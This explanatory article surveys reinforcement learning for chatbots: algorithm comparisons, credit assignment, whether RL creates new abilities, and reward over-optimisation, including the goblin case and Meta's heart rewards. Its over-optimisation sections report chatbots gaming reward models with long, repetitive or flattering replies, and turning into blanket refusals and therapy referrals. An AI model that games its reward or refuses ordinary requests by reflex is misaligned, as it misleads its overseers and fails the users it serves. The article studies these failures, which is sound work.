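For a single prompt, the three versions differ only in scale. Across prompts, the division gives more weight to those with lopsided results. It doubles the advantages in this example, but it would have multiplied them by 2.3 if only one reply in four had succeeded.

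Subtracting the group average also removes the effect of an easily pleased audience. In the earlier example, the two birthday poems scored 3 and 2, and the two explanations of a tax bill scored 1 and 0. Both pairs produce advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. But when all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Ahmadian and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that the simpler methods suffice. They trained two open models, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 billion, to summarise forum posts and to answer requests in a dialogue dataset. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

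| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four replies per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two replies per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline for each token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

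The third and fourth rows are the most direct comparison of the two descriptions of a reply. One method treats the whole reply as a single action, the other treats each token as an action, and they perform about equally well.

PPO's poor results are more suspect. On dialogue with Llama, its replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, while RLOO's averaged about 60, so that run may have gone wrong. PPO is hard to tune, which is a reason to prefer something simpler, but a badly tuned run is weak evidence of what PPO can do when tuned well. Ahmadian and colleagues also relied on GPT-4's judgments without checking them against human preferences.

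Differences were much smaller in a later comparison by Yue and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with six algorithms in the same software, sampling eight replies per prompt. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On problems not used in training, the model's accuracy rose from 10.2% to 28.1% with RLOO, 26.8% with PPO and 25.1% with GRPO. The other three algorithms fell between 23.8% and 28.0%. RLOO came first again, but PPO did better than GRPO. The best and worst algorithms were 4.3 percentage points apart, while every algorithm raised accuracy by at least 13.6 points.

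Dropping the value network therefore seems to do little harm, and it saves a good deal of memory. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO has become the standard algorithm when a program can check the answer. But GRPO requires the model to write several replies to each prompt, which is slow.

### Credit for a token or a step

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a reply the same advantage. If a model sets up an equation correctly and then makes a sign error, the update makes both the equation and the error less likely. If it takes useless steps but still reaches the right answer, the update makes those steps more likely.

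These mistakes cancel out over enough replies. The correct equation appears more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, so on balance it gains probability. But this takes many samples, because equal credit spreads the randomness of the final reward over every position, including the many that had no influence on it (*OPPO*, 2026).

Ideal credit would follow the model's prospects. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when it starts to write. A good equation raises the chance to 60%, the sign error cuts it to 10%, and the final answer is wrong. The credits are the changes:

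(0.6 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.1) = 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.5.

The intermediate values cancel, so the credits always add up to the final reward minus the initial expectation. A group average that correctly estimated the initial chance would instead give every token −0.5. Under ideal credit assignment, the sign error gets almost all the blame and the equation gets positive credit.

The prospects at a given point in a reply are hard to estimate. PPO's value network is supposed to learn them, but Zhang notes that it is hard for a network to give reliable estimates across thousands of tokens. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, instead has the model finish the reply several times from that point and averages the rewards. Its developers reported better results than ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Zhang cautions that feeding the text back in may not exactly restore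 the model's original state, which adds some noise. At four continuations per token, a 500-token reply would need 2,000 continuations, so other methods estimate only at the boundaries between steps. One of them, SPO, divides the reasoning into segments, with a boundary, for example, where the model finishes setting up an equation and begins to solve it.

A *process reward model* is a network trained to score each step of a solution. People can supply the labels, but Math-Shepherd produced them automatically, counting a step as correct if enough continuations from it reached the right answer. The designer still has to decide how to combine the scores. If the reward is their sum, the language model being trained can increase it by adding safe steps that contribute nothing. PURE therefore values a partial solution by the lowest score among the steps still to come.

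Most of these methods need an answer that a program can check, but at least one works with human feedback. RED, which Zhang also describes, uses the internal activity of an ordinary reward model to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. It needs no new labels, and according to Zhang it trained models better than giving every token the same credit.

Zhang found 69 papers on this problem from January 2024 to July 2026, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that spreads credit unevenly without adding a value network. Finer credit is probably more useful for longer outputs. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, where replies were only about as long as a short paragraph, using a baseline for each token did not improve results. Zhang judges that equal credit still works reasonably well for solutions of a few thousand tokens but becomes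 a serious handicap when a model acts over many turns.

Giving every token in a reply equal credit also doesn't force the model to change equally at every token. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a copy they had trained with GRPO, which gave every token in a reply the same credit. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then had the original model write the replies, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Assigning credit more finely within each reply might have found these tokens sooner, but the experiment didn't test that.

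### Starting from a model that can write

An untrained CartPole agent pushes at random and still earns some reward, because the pole takes a while to fall, but a language model that chose tokens at random would earn practically none. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. Even if a trillion trillion of them were acceptable answers, the model would need about 10²¹ attempts to produce one. No reward model could help, because all the attempts it scored would be equally worthless.

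Pretraining removes this obstacle before the first reward. Ahmadian and colleagues found that their Llama model, which had also been trained to imitate good answers, typically put about 60% of its probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16 after the first token. If the most likely token had a 60% probability at each of ten steps, the model would write that sequence about once in 165 attempts. It could also write many other sensible sequences. Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that this is why REINFORCE works here despite its poor reputation for generating language. The earlier failures came from models that started from random weights or weak training.

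The starting point also shapes what the model can discover. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both helps and limits the model. It lets the model produce replies good enough to earn a reward, but nearly all the replies it tries resemble text it would have written anyway, and those that don't are usually nonsense and earn nothing. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and improved until it surpassed human play. It is less clear how far reinforcement learning can take a chatbot beyond what it first learned from human writing.

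### New abilities or sharper ones

Most of the evidence on this comes from problems with checkable answers and uses a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should do better than the original at any *k*, but if training only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the original should catch up as *k* grows.

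Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts. The trained models solved more problems at small *k*, but the originals overtook them at large *k*. In one run, pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On 30 AIME problems, the original model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Models trained by *distillation*, which means imitating a stronger model's solutions, solved more problems than the original at every *k*.

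Lucky guesses could explain part of this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would hit a given answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 problems in an easier set and for 5 of 6 AIME problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests. They showed that the original model assigns quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this argument is weaker because it is based on only two problems.

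Other results suggest the opposite. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the curves crossed on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model, but a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original at every *k* tested. On Zebra puzzles, logic problems that are probably rarer in pretraining data, both sizes solved problems that the originals couldn't. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

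One reason for the disagreement is that "new" has no sharp meaning here. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 6 times in a million, which is effectively never. If training raises each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. The complete solution is new in practice, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving sub-tasks the model can already solve.

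Both sides agree that if all the replies in a group fail, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems just beyond a model's reach, from which it has most to learn, therefore provide no signal. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this, much as Hosu and Rebedea's saved positions brought an Atari agent closer to its first reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the wider debate unresolved but reports some consensus that training sharpens the model where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

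In the token-swapping experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the original model solved 61.6% of problems with 256 attempts at each, and the trained model solved 61.4%. A combination of the two solved 67.5%, which is significantly more than the trained model alone, although its lead over the original could be due to chance. The trained model's choices were apparently more useful than its own results at large *k* suggest. It had also lost variety and began nearly every solution in the same way, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

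Some of the gain was surprisingly superficial. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the full improvement. Imitating the trained model's other habits didn't work. For example, it often wrote "Wait" before checking its reasoning, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the original model's solutions by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model better at detecting errors in its reasoning. They did not test this directly, and a more flexible rule might do better than the fixed ones they tried.

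These studies trained models of at most 32 billion parameters on single replies, so they don't set a limit for larger models or longer training. They also used tasks with right and wrong answers. For a chatbot trained on human approval, sharpening may be most of what the company wants, since a user usually reads one reply and doesn't benefit from a better one the model would have written on its fiftieth attempt. Losing variety matters more when people want different things, because a model that settles on one style of answer gives users fewer alternatives to reward.

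## What happens when a learned reward is pushed too far

A chatbot trained for too long against a reward model can earn higher scores for replies that people would like less. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem does not arise when the reward is the true result of a game, as it was for AlphaGo Zero. More training may bring no improvement, but a win means the same thing at the end of training as it did at the start.

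A game's score can also be a poor measure of the intended goal, as it was in CoastRunners. But the game awarded points by a fixed rule, which its designers could in principle have read and found faulty before training. A reward model has millions or billions of internal numbers instead of a readable rule. Its scores can match people's judgments on every ordinary reply and still be badly wrong on unusual ones.

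### Beyond the replies that people judged

A reward model usually learns from judgements of replies that an earlier version of the chatbot wrote. Suppose those replies ran from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they contained more detail. The reward model learns to score longer replies higher, and at first the policy improves by writing more. By the time it writes 800 words, the extra text is repetition, but nobody judged a reply that long, so no label corrects the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and report seeing trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

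A milder problem would remain even if the policy kept to familiar kinds of reply. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it, and picking high scores selects for both. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of a reply with score *c* is

c × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

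If quality and error have equal variance, a reply that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and a reply that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Higher-scoring replies are therefore still better on average. With this kind of error, training improves quality less than it raises scores, but it doesn't make quality worse. Quality can fall while scores rise only if the error is larger for some kinds of reply than for others, or takes extreme values that a normal distribution would almost never produce.

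### A large model in place of the judges

A researcher would need human judgements at every stage of many training runs to find the point at which quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the *gold* model and defined its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, with the higher-scoring reply in each pair marked as the better one. The researchers kept a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller *proxy* reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised the chatbot only for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

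They optimised either through reinforcement learning with PPO or through *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. This second method samples *n* replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger *n* means stronger optimisation.

To measure how far each method had moved from the original chatbot, they used the KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty:

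KL = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)].

The sum runs over all possible replies *y* to the prompt *x*. It is zero if the new policy gives every reply the same probability as the reference model, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on replies that the reference model rarely produces. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 for 10 replies, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

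Two simple curves fitted the results, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score is set to zero at the start. Each curve has a coefficient α for the early gains and a coefficient β for the losses that eventually exceed them. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. This β is not the one that sets the strength of a KL penalty. The last three rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

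| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance *d* | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | βe<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |
| Distance at which all the gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | About 2.7 times the peak distance |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The gold score rises to about 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20. It then falls, and at a distance of 12.2 the chatbot is no better than before training. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked, so someone who watched only the proxy would have seen no reason to stop.

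Gao and colleagues chose the curve for best-of-n sampling using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is probably wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

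One riddle from the experiments shows that the gold model, which Gao and colleagues treat as the truth, is itself a reward model with faults. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 replies, a small proxy chose "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). From 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and from 30,000, a description of a pothole (gold 0.55). Gao and colleagues warn that single questions don't follow the average trend. But the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the answer to the riddle. The experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

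### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models did better. Gao and colleagues kept the chatbot at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. As they increased the size of the reward model, β fell smoothly for both methods. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so larger reward models mainly delayed and softened the decline.

More comparisons also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

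Gao and colleagues compared chatbots of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to how soon they exploited the reward model's weaknesses. The gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger chatbot gained less from training because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers expected that much more capable models might one day manipulate a reward model deliberately, which could change the result.

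Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question of data, which Gao and colleagues had left without a clear formula. Their theory treats training as a search for the best item in a random sample. If the quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of *n* random replies is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Finding it costs a KL divergence of roughly log n, which explains why gains grow with the square root of the divergence. But the trainer also has to know which reply is best. *M* comparisons cover at most 2M replies and reveal nothing about the others, so the number of comparisons sets a second limit. Together the two limits give

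gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and *p* is the chance that a given reply suits a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise the limit. The limit also rises very slowly with more data. Apart from the constants inside the logarithm, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that each could reach with best-of-n sampling from up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. These results rule out rapid growth but don't distinguish between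 the two slowest curves for this proxy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit best by a small margin. The trend also held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. They did not train a chatbot or use human judges, so the experiment tests the value of more comparisons but not the dynamics of reinforcement learning.

### Evidence from human comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments at Anthropic with reward models trained on real human judgements. The researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained chatbots against the first model and used the second as a check. The two models agreed closely until the chatbot had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's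 scores rose above the second's, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting errors peculiar to the first model. Larger reward models were again more robust. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss errors both models share, so it probably detects over-optimisation late.

For much of training, the reward rose in a nearly straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size ε to the policy. The reward changes in proportion to ε, because the original chatbot was not at a maximum of the reward. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so it grows in proportion to ε². The increase in reward is therefore proportional to √KL. This argument holds only for small changes, so the nearly straight line suggests that the policy stayed fairly close to the original chatbot for most of training.

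Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues had seen over-optimisation in their chatbots' replies. Many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers attribute this to how they collected data on harmful requests. Raters had picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a sophisticated answer. A blanket refusal or a referral to a professional scored near the top of the data's range for harmlessness, so the chatbots learned to give one everywhere. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

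Methods without a separate reward model have the same weakness, because the policy still extrapolates from a limited set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, although a quadratic in *d* did about equally well. Correcting for the length of replies didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that over-optimisation can begin before training completes one pass through the data.

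### What the KL penalty does

The usual defence is the KL penalty. With it, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>),

where the first term is the average reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert traces the need for it to the chatbot's starting point, since careless optimisation could destroy abilities that the model already has.

The policy that maximises this objective is the one that DPO uses in its derivation:

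π\*(y | x) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

To see why it is the best, substitute it into the objective, which for a single prompt becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so every other policy scores lower than π\*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The reference model writes reply A with probability 0.1 and reply B with probability 0.9, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. If β is 0.5, A gets a weight of 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, and B gets a weight of 0.9. Dividing by the total gives A a probability of about 0.45. If β is 0.1, A's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and A's probability rises above 0.999.

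| Policy, with β = 0.5 | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Best policy (A 45% of the time) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

A strong penalty leaves B in use more than half the time. This limits the damage if the reward model has overrated A, but misses an improvement if A really is the better reply. The formula is the same in both cases, so the penalty can't distinguish improvements from mistakes. Using it assumes that the reward model is more trustworthy close to the reference model.

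At the optimum, a reply that the reference model almost never writes can also become common if the learned reward mistakenly scores it highly. Suppose the reference model writes a nonsensical reply once in a million attempts, and all its other replies score zero. The nonsensical reply gets half of the total probability once its score reaches β log 1,000,000, or 13.8β. With β at 0.1, a score of about 1.4 is enough. In practice, training usually stops well before the optimum and may never sample that reply.

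It is unclear how much protection the penalty gives in practice. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001, and their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the deduction was typically less than 0.1. They suspected the penalty was unnecessary. Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the reference model. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings, and PPO already limits how fast a policy changes.

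*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares ordinary KL-penalised training with a method that encourages varied replies but has no reference model. The KL-penalised training remained stable, but the other method was fragile. It over-optimised severely with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, although models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KL divergences without an immediate collapse. A KL divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

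### When the penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identified a case in which no positive β guarantees a good result. It writes the measured reward as the sum of a reply's true value and the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how often the error is enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, while height is light-tailed.

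With heavy-tailed error, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. It does this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing a reply with an enormous error. Suppose the reference model produces a reply with an error above 1,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that does so once in a thousand attempts gains at least about 1 point of average reward, and its KL divergence is only about 0.006. If errors above *t* have a probability of 1/t², as in this example, the KL divergence needed for the same gain keeps falling as *t* grows. It is about 0.00001 if the gain comes from errors above a million.

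This doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If errors above *t* had a probability of e<sup>−t</sup>, the reference model would almost never exceed 1,000, and a policy that did so once in a thousand attempts would have a KL divergence of about 1 from it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty is weakened.

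That guarantee probably did not apply to the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where gold scores fell, because the errors there were not independent of quality. A reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on long, repetitive replies, which are also bad ones. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that independence seems not to hold in practice. A reward model with light-tailed errors can therefore still fail if those errors depend on quality.

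They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. In one test, they scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chatbot, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Random strings of tokens gave a less clear result for one of the models. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but the best one they found was useless to a policy under a KL penalty. Using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These models therefore seem safe from the catastrophic case, though results from two fairly small models are weak evidence about future ones. The theorem also shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will find them.

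A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A company training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback could bound the reward by using the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, which lies between 0 and 1, instead of the raw score. No single reply could then receive an enormous reward. But the replies would still rank in the same order, so a flattering reply that scored above an honest one would continue to do so.

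### Fresh labels and several reward models

Over-optimisation begins when a chatbot writes replies unlike those in the reward model's training data, so one remedy is to have people judge the new replies. About once a week, Bai and colleagues had raters compare replies from their latest chatbots, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and chatbots.

To check that the benefit didn't come simply from more data, they trained two chatbots with the same settings and the same amount of data. One chatbot's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies mostly from the original chatbot. The other's learned from an even mixture of those comparisons, comparisons of replies selected by an earlier reward model, and comparisons of replies from chatbots already trained with RLHF. Raters clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the mixture.

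The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much fresh labels could help. Gao and colleagues imagine dividing a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve, the total is

k × (d/k) [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from relabelling. In the earlier example, with α at 1 and β at 0.4, one round over a distance of 4.5 gives a gold score of 1.8, and two rounds over the same total distance give about 3.0. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. As replies improve, it becomes harder to tell which is better. Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model predicted raters' choices with 74% accuracy on the original chatbot's replies but only 67% on replies from chatbots trained with RLHF.

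Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. Suppose three models score a strange reply at 9, 2 and 1, and a sensible one at 5, 5 and 4. The strange reply would win if only the first model were used. The sensible one would win narrowly on the average score, by 4.7 to 4, and clearly on the lowest score, by 4 to 1. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such *ensembles* reduced over-optimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". However, models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes. If long replies usually won in the data, all three models may score long replies too highly.

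Neither remedy helps when people's own judgments are wrong. New labels can correct a reward model that gives high scores to 800-word answers raters dislike, but if users enjoy flattery, their new ratings will reinforce its high score.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also cause problems too small for an average score to reveal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in its replies. OpenAI saw little cause for concern until complaints increased with GPT-5.4.

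Investigators found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

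OpenAI had applied this reward only when the chatbot was playing the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. The company also describes a feedback loop in which training made creature metaphors more common, some of the resulting replies became examples for later models to imitate, and those models then used the metaphors more readily. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding product, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction was not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

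OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from human judgements, and it published no measurements showing quality rising and then falling. The case is therefore evidence of a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour, rather than of the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. It does show how defences against over-optimisation can fail. A KL penalty discourages large departures from the reference model, but one mention of a goblin in a long reply is a small departure. Removing the original reward was also not enough to end the habit once it had entered the examples for later models.

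### "Just barely RL"

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that these problems set RLHF apart from the reinforcement learning used to master Go. He imagined training AlphaGo the way companies train chatbots. People would say which of two board positions they liked better. A reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 such comparisons to imitate these judgments, which Karpathy calls a "vibe check", and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

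Karpathy gives two reasons why training a game-playing program on people's impressions of positions would fail. Those impressions are a poor substitute for winning. Worse, the program would soon discover strange positions that the reward model scored highly by accident. He says chatbots do the same and may end up answering many prompts with nonsense such as "The the the the the". Engineers can add these failures to the training data, but the chatbot will find others, so engineers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

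The experiments support his claim that training against a fixed reward model has to stop at some point. They give less support to the suggestion that adding new labels is futile, since Bai and colleagues obtained better chatbots that way. Whether his name for the method fits depends partly on definitions, since OpenAI Five and many chatbots learned with the same algorithm, PPO.

In the same post, Karpathy explains that RLHF is still useful because judging is often easier than writing. An ordinary rater would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could easily pick the best of several, so RLHF can produce better replies than its raters could write themselves. Swamy and colleagues' experiments with summaries suggest a similar advantage for networks.

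This reply also exposes a weakness in the Go example. Judging a Go position well takes much of the skill needed to play well, so human judgments would add little, especially as the rules already determine who won at the end of the game. Karpathy's argument shows that a true reward is better than a learned one where both exist, but poems, jokes and summaries have no true reward, so the choice is between a learned reward and none.

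Karpathy wrote at the time that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open-ended domain. Lambert describes how DeepSeek and others have since trained language models at large scale on problems with checkable answers. This resolves part of his complaint, though such problems are not open-ended in the way Karpathy's examples were. Karpathy has since become doubtful about reinforcement learning for language models more generally, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

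Judging has a large advantage over writing for a short poem, which a rater can read in full and enjoy or not. The advantage shrinks when a reply takes expertise or time to check, as with the programs and long passages that Wen and colleagues used. A rater may then find it easy to choose a reply but still choose the wrong one.

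## Three chatbots trained or tested on user reactions

Most of the experiments described so far relied on paid raters or on language models used in their place. Meta and OpenAI have also published accounts of using clicks from their own users. Meta rewarded one chatbot for earning heart reactions and decided against rewarding another directly for clicks. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to ChatGPT's training reward in April 2025 and withdrew the resulting model within days.

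### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to receive more of these hearts, using a method they call RLUF.

They chose hearts over thumbs after checking how each reaction correlated with users coming back. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring more people back, since people who already like the chatbot may both click hearts and return.

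Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. The researchers labelled those replies 1 and all others 0, so a reply that a user liked but did not mark with a heart counted the same as one that a user disliked. They then trained a reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns of conversation.

### Turning one heart in a thousand into one in ten

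Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. A random million replies would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so collecting 100,000 at that rate would take about 100 million replies.

This changes the reward model's predictions in a simple way. At the natural rate, the odds of a heart are 1 to 999. In the training set they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times as high. If the researchers discarded replies without hearts at random, the odds rise by the same factor for every kind of reply. The score *r* in the formula for thumbs is the logarithm of the odds,

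r = log [p / (1 − p)],

so multiplying the odds by 111 adds log 111, or about 4.7, to every score.

A reply with a true chance of 0.1% therefore gets a prediction of 10%, and one with a true chance of 0.2% gets 18%. The predictions are far too high, but the better reply still ranks first. Subtracting 4.7 from the score before converting it to a probability gives the true chance.

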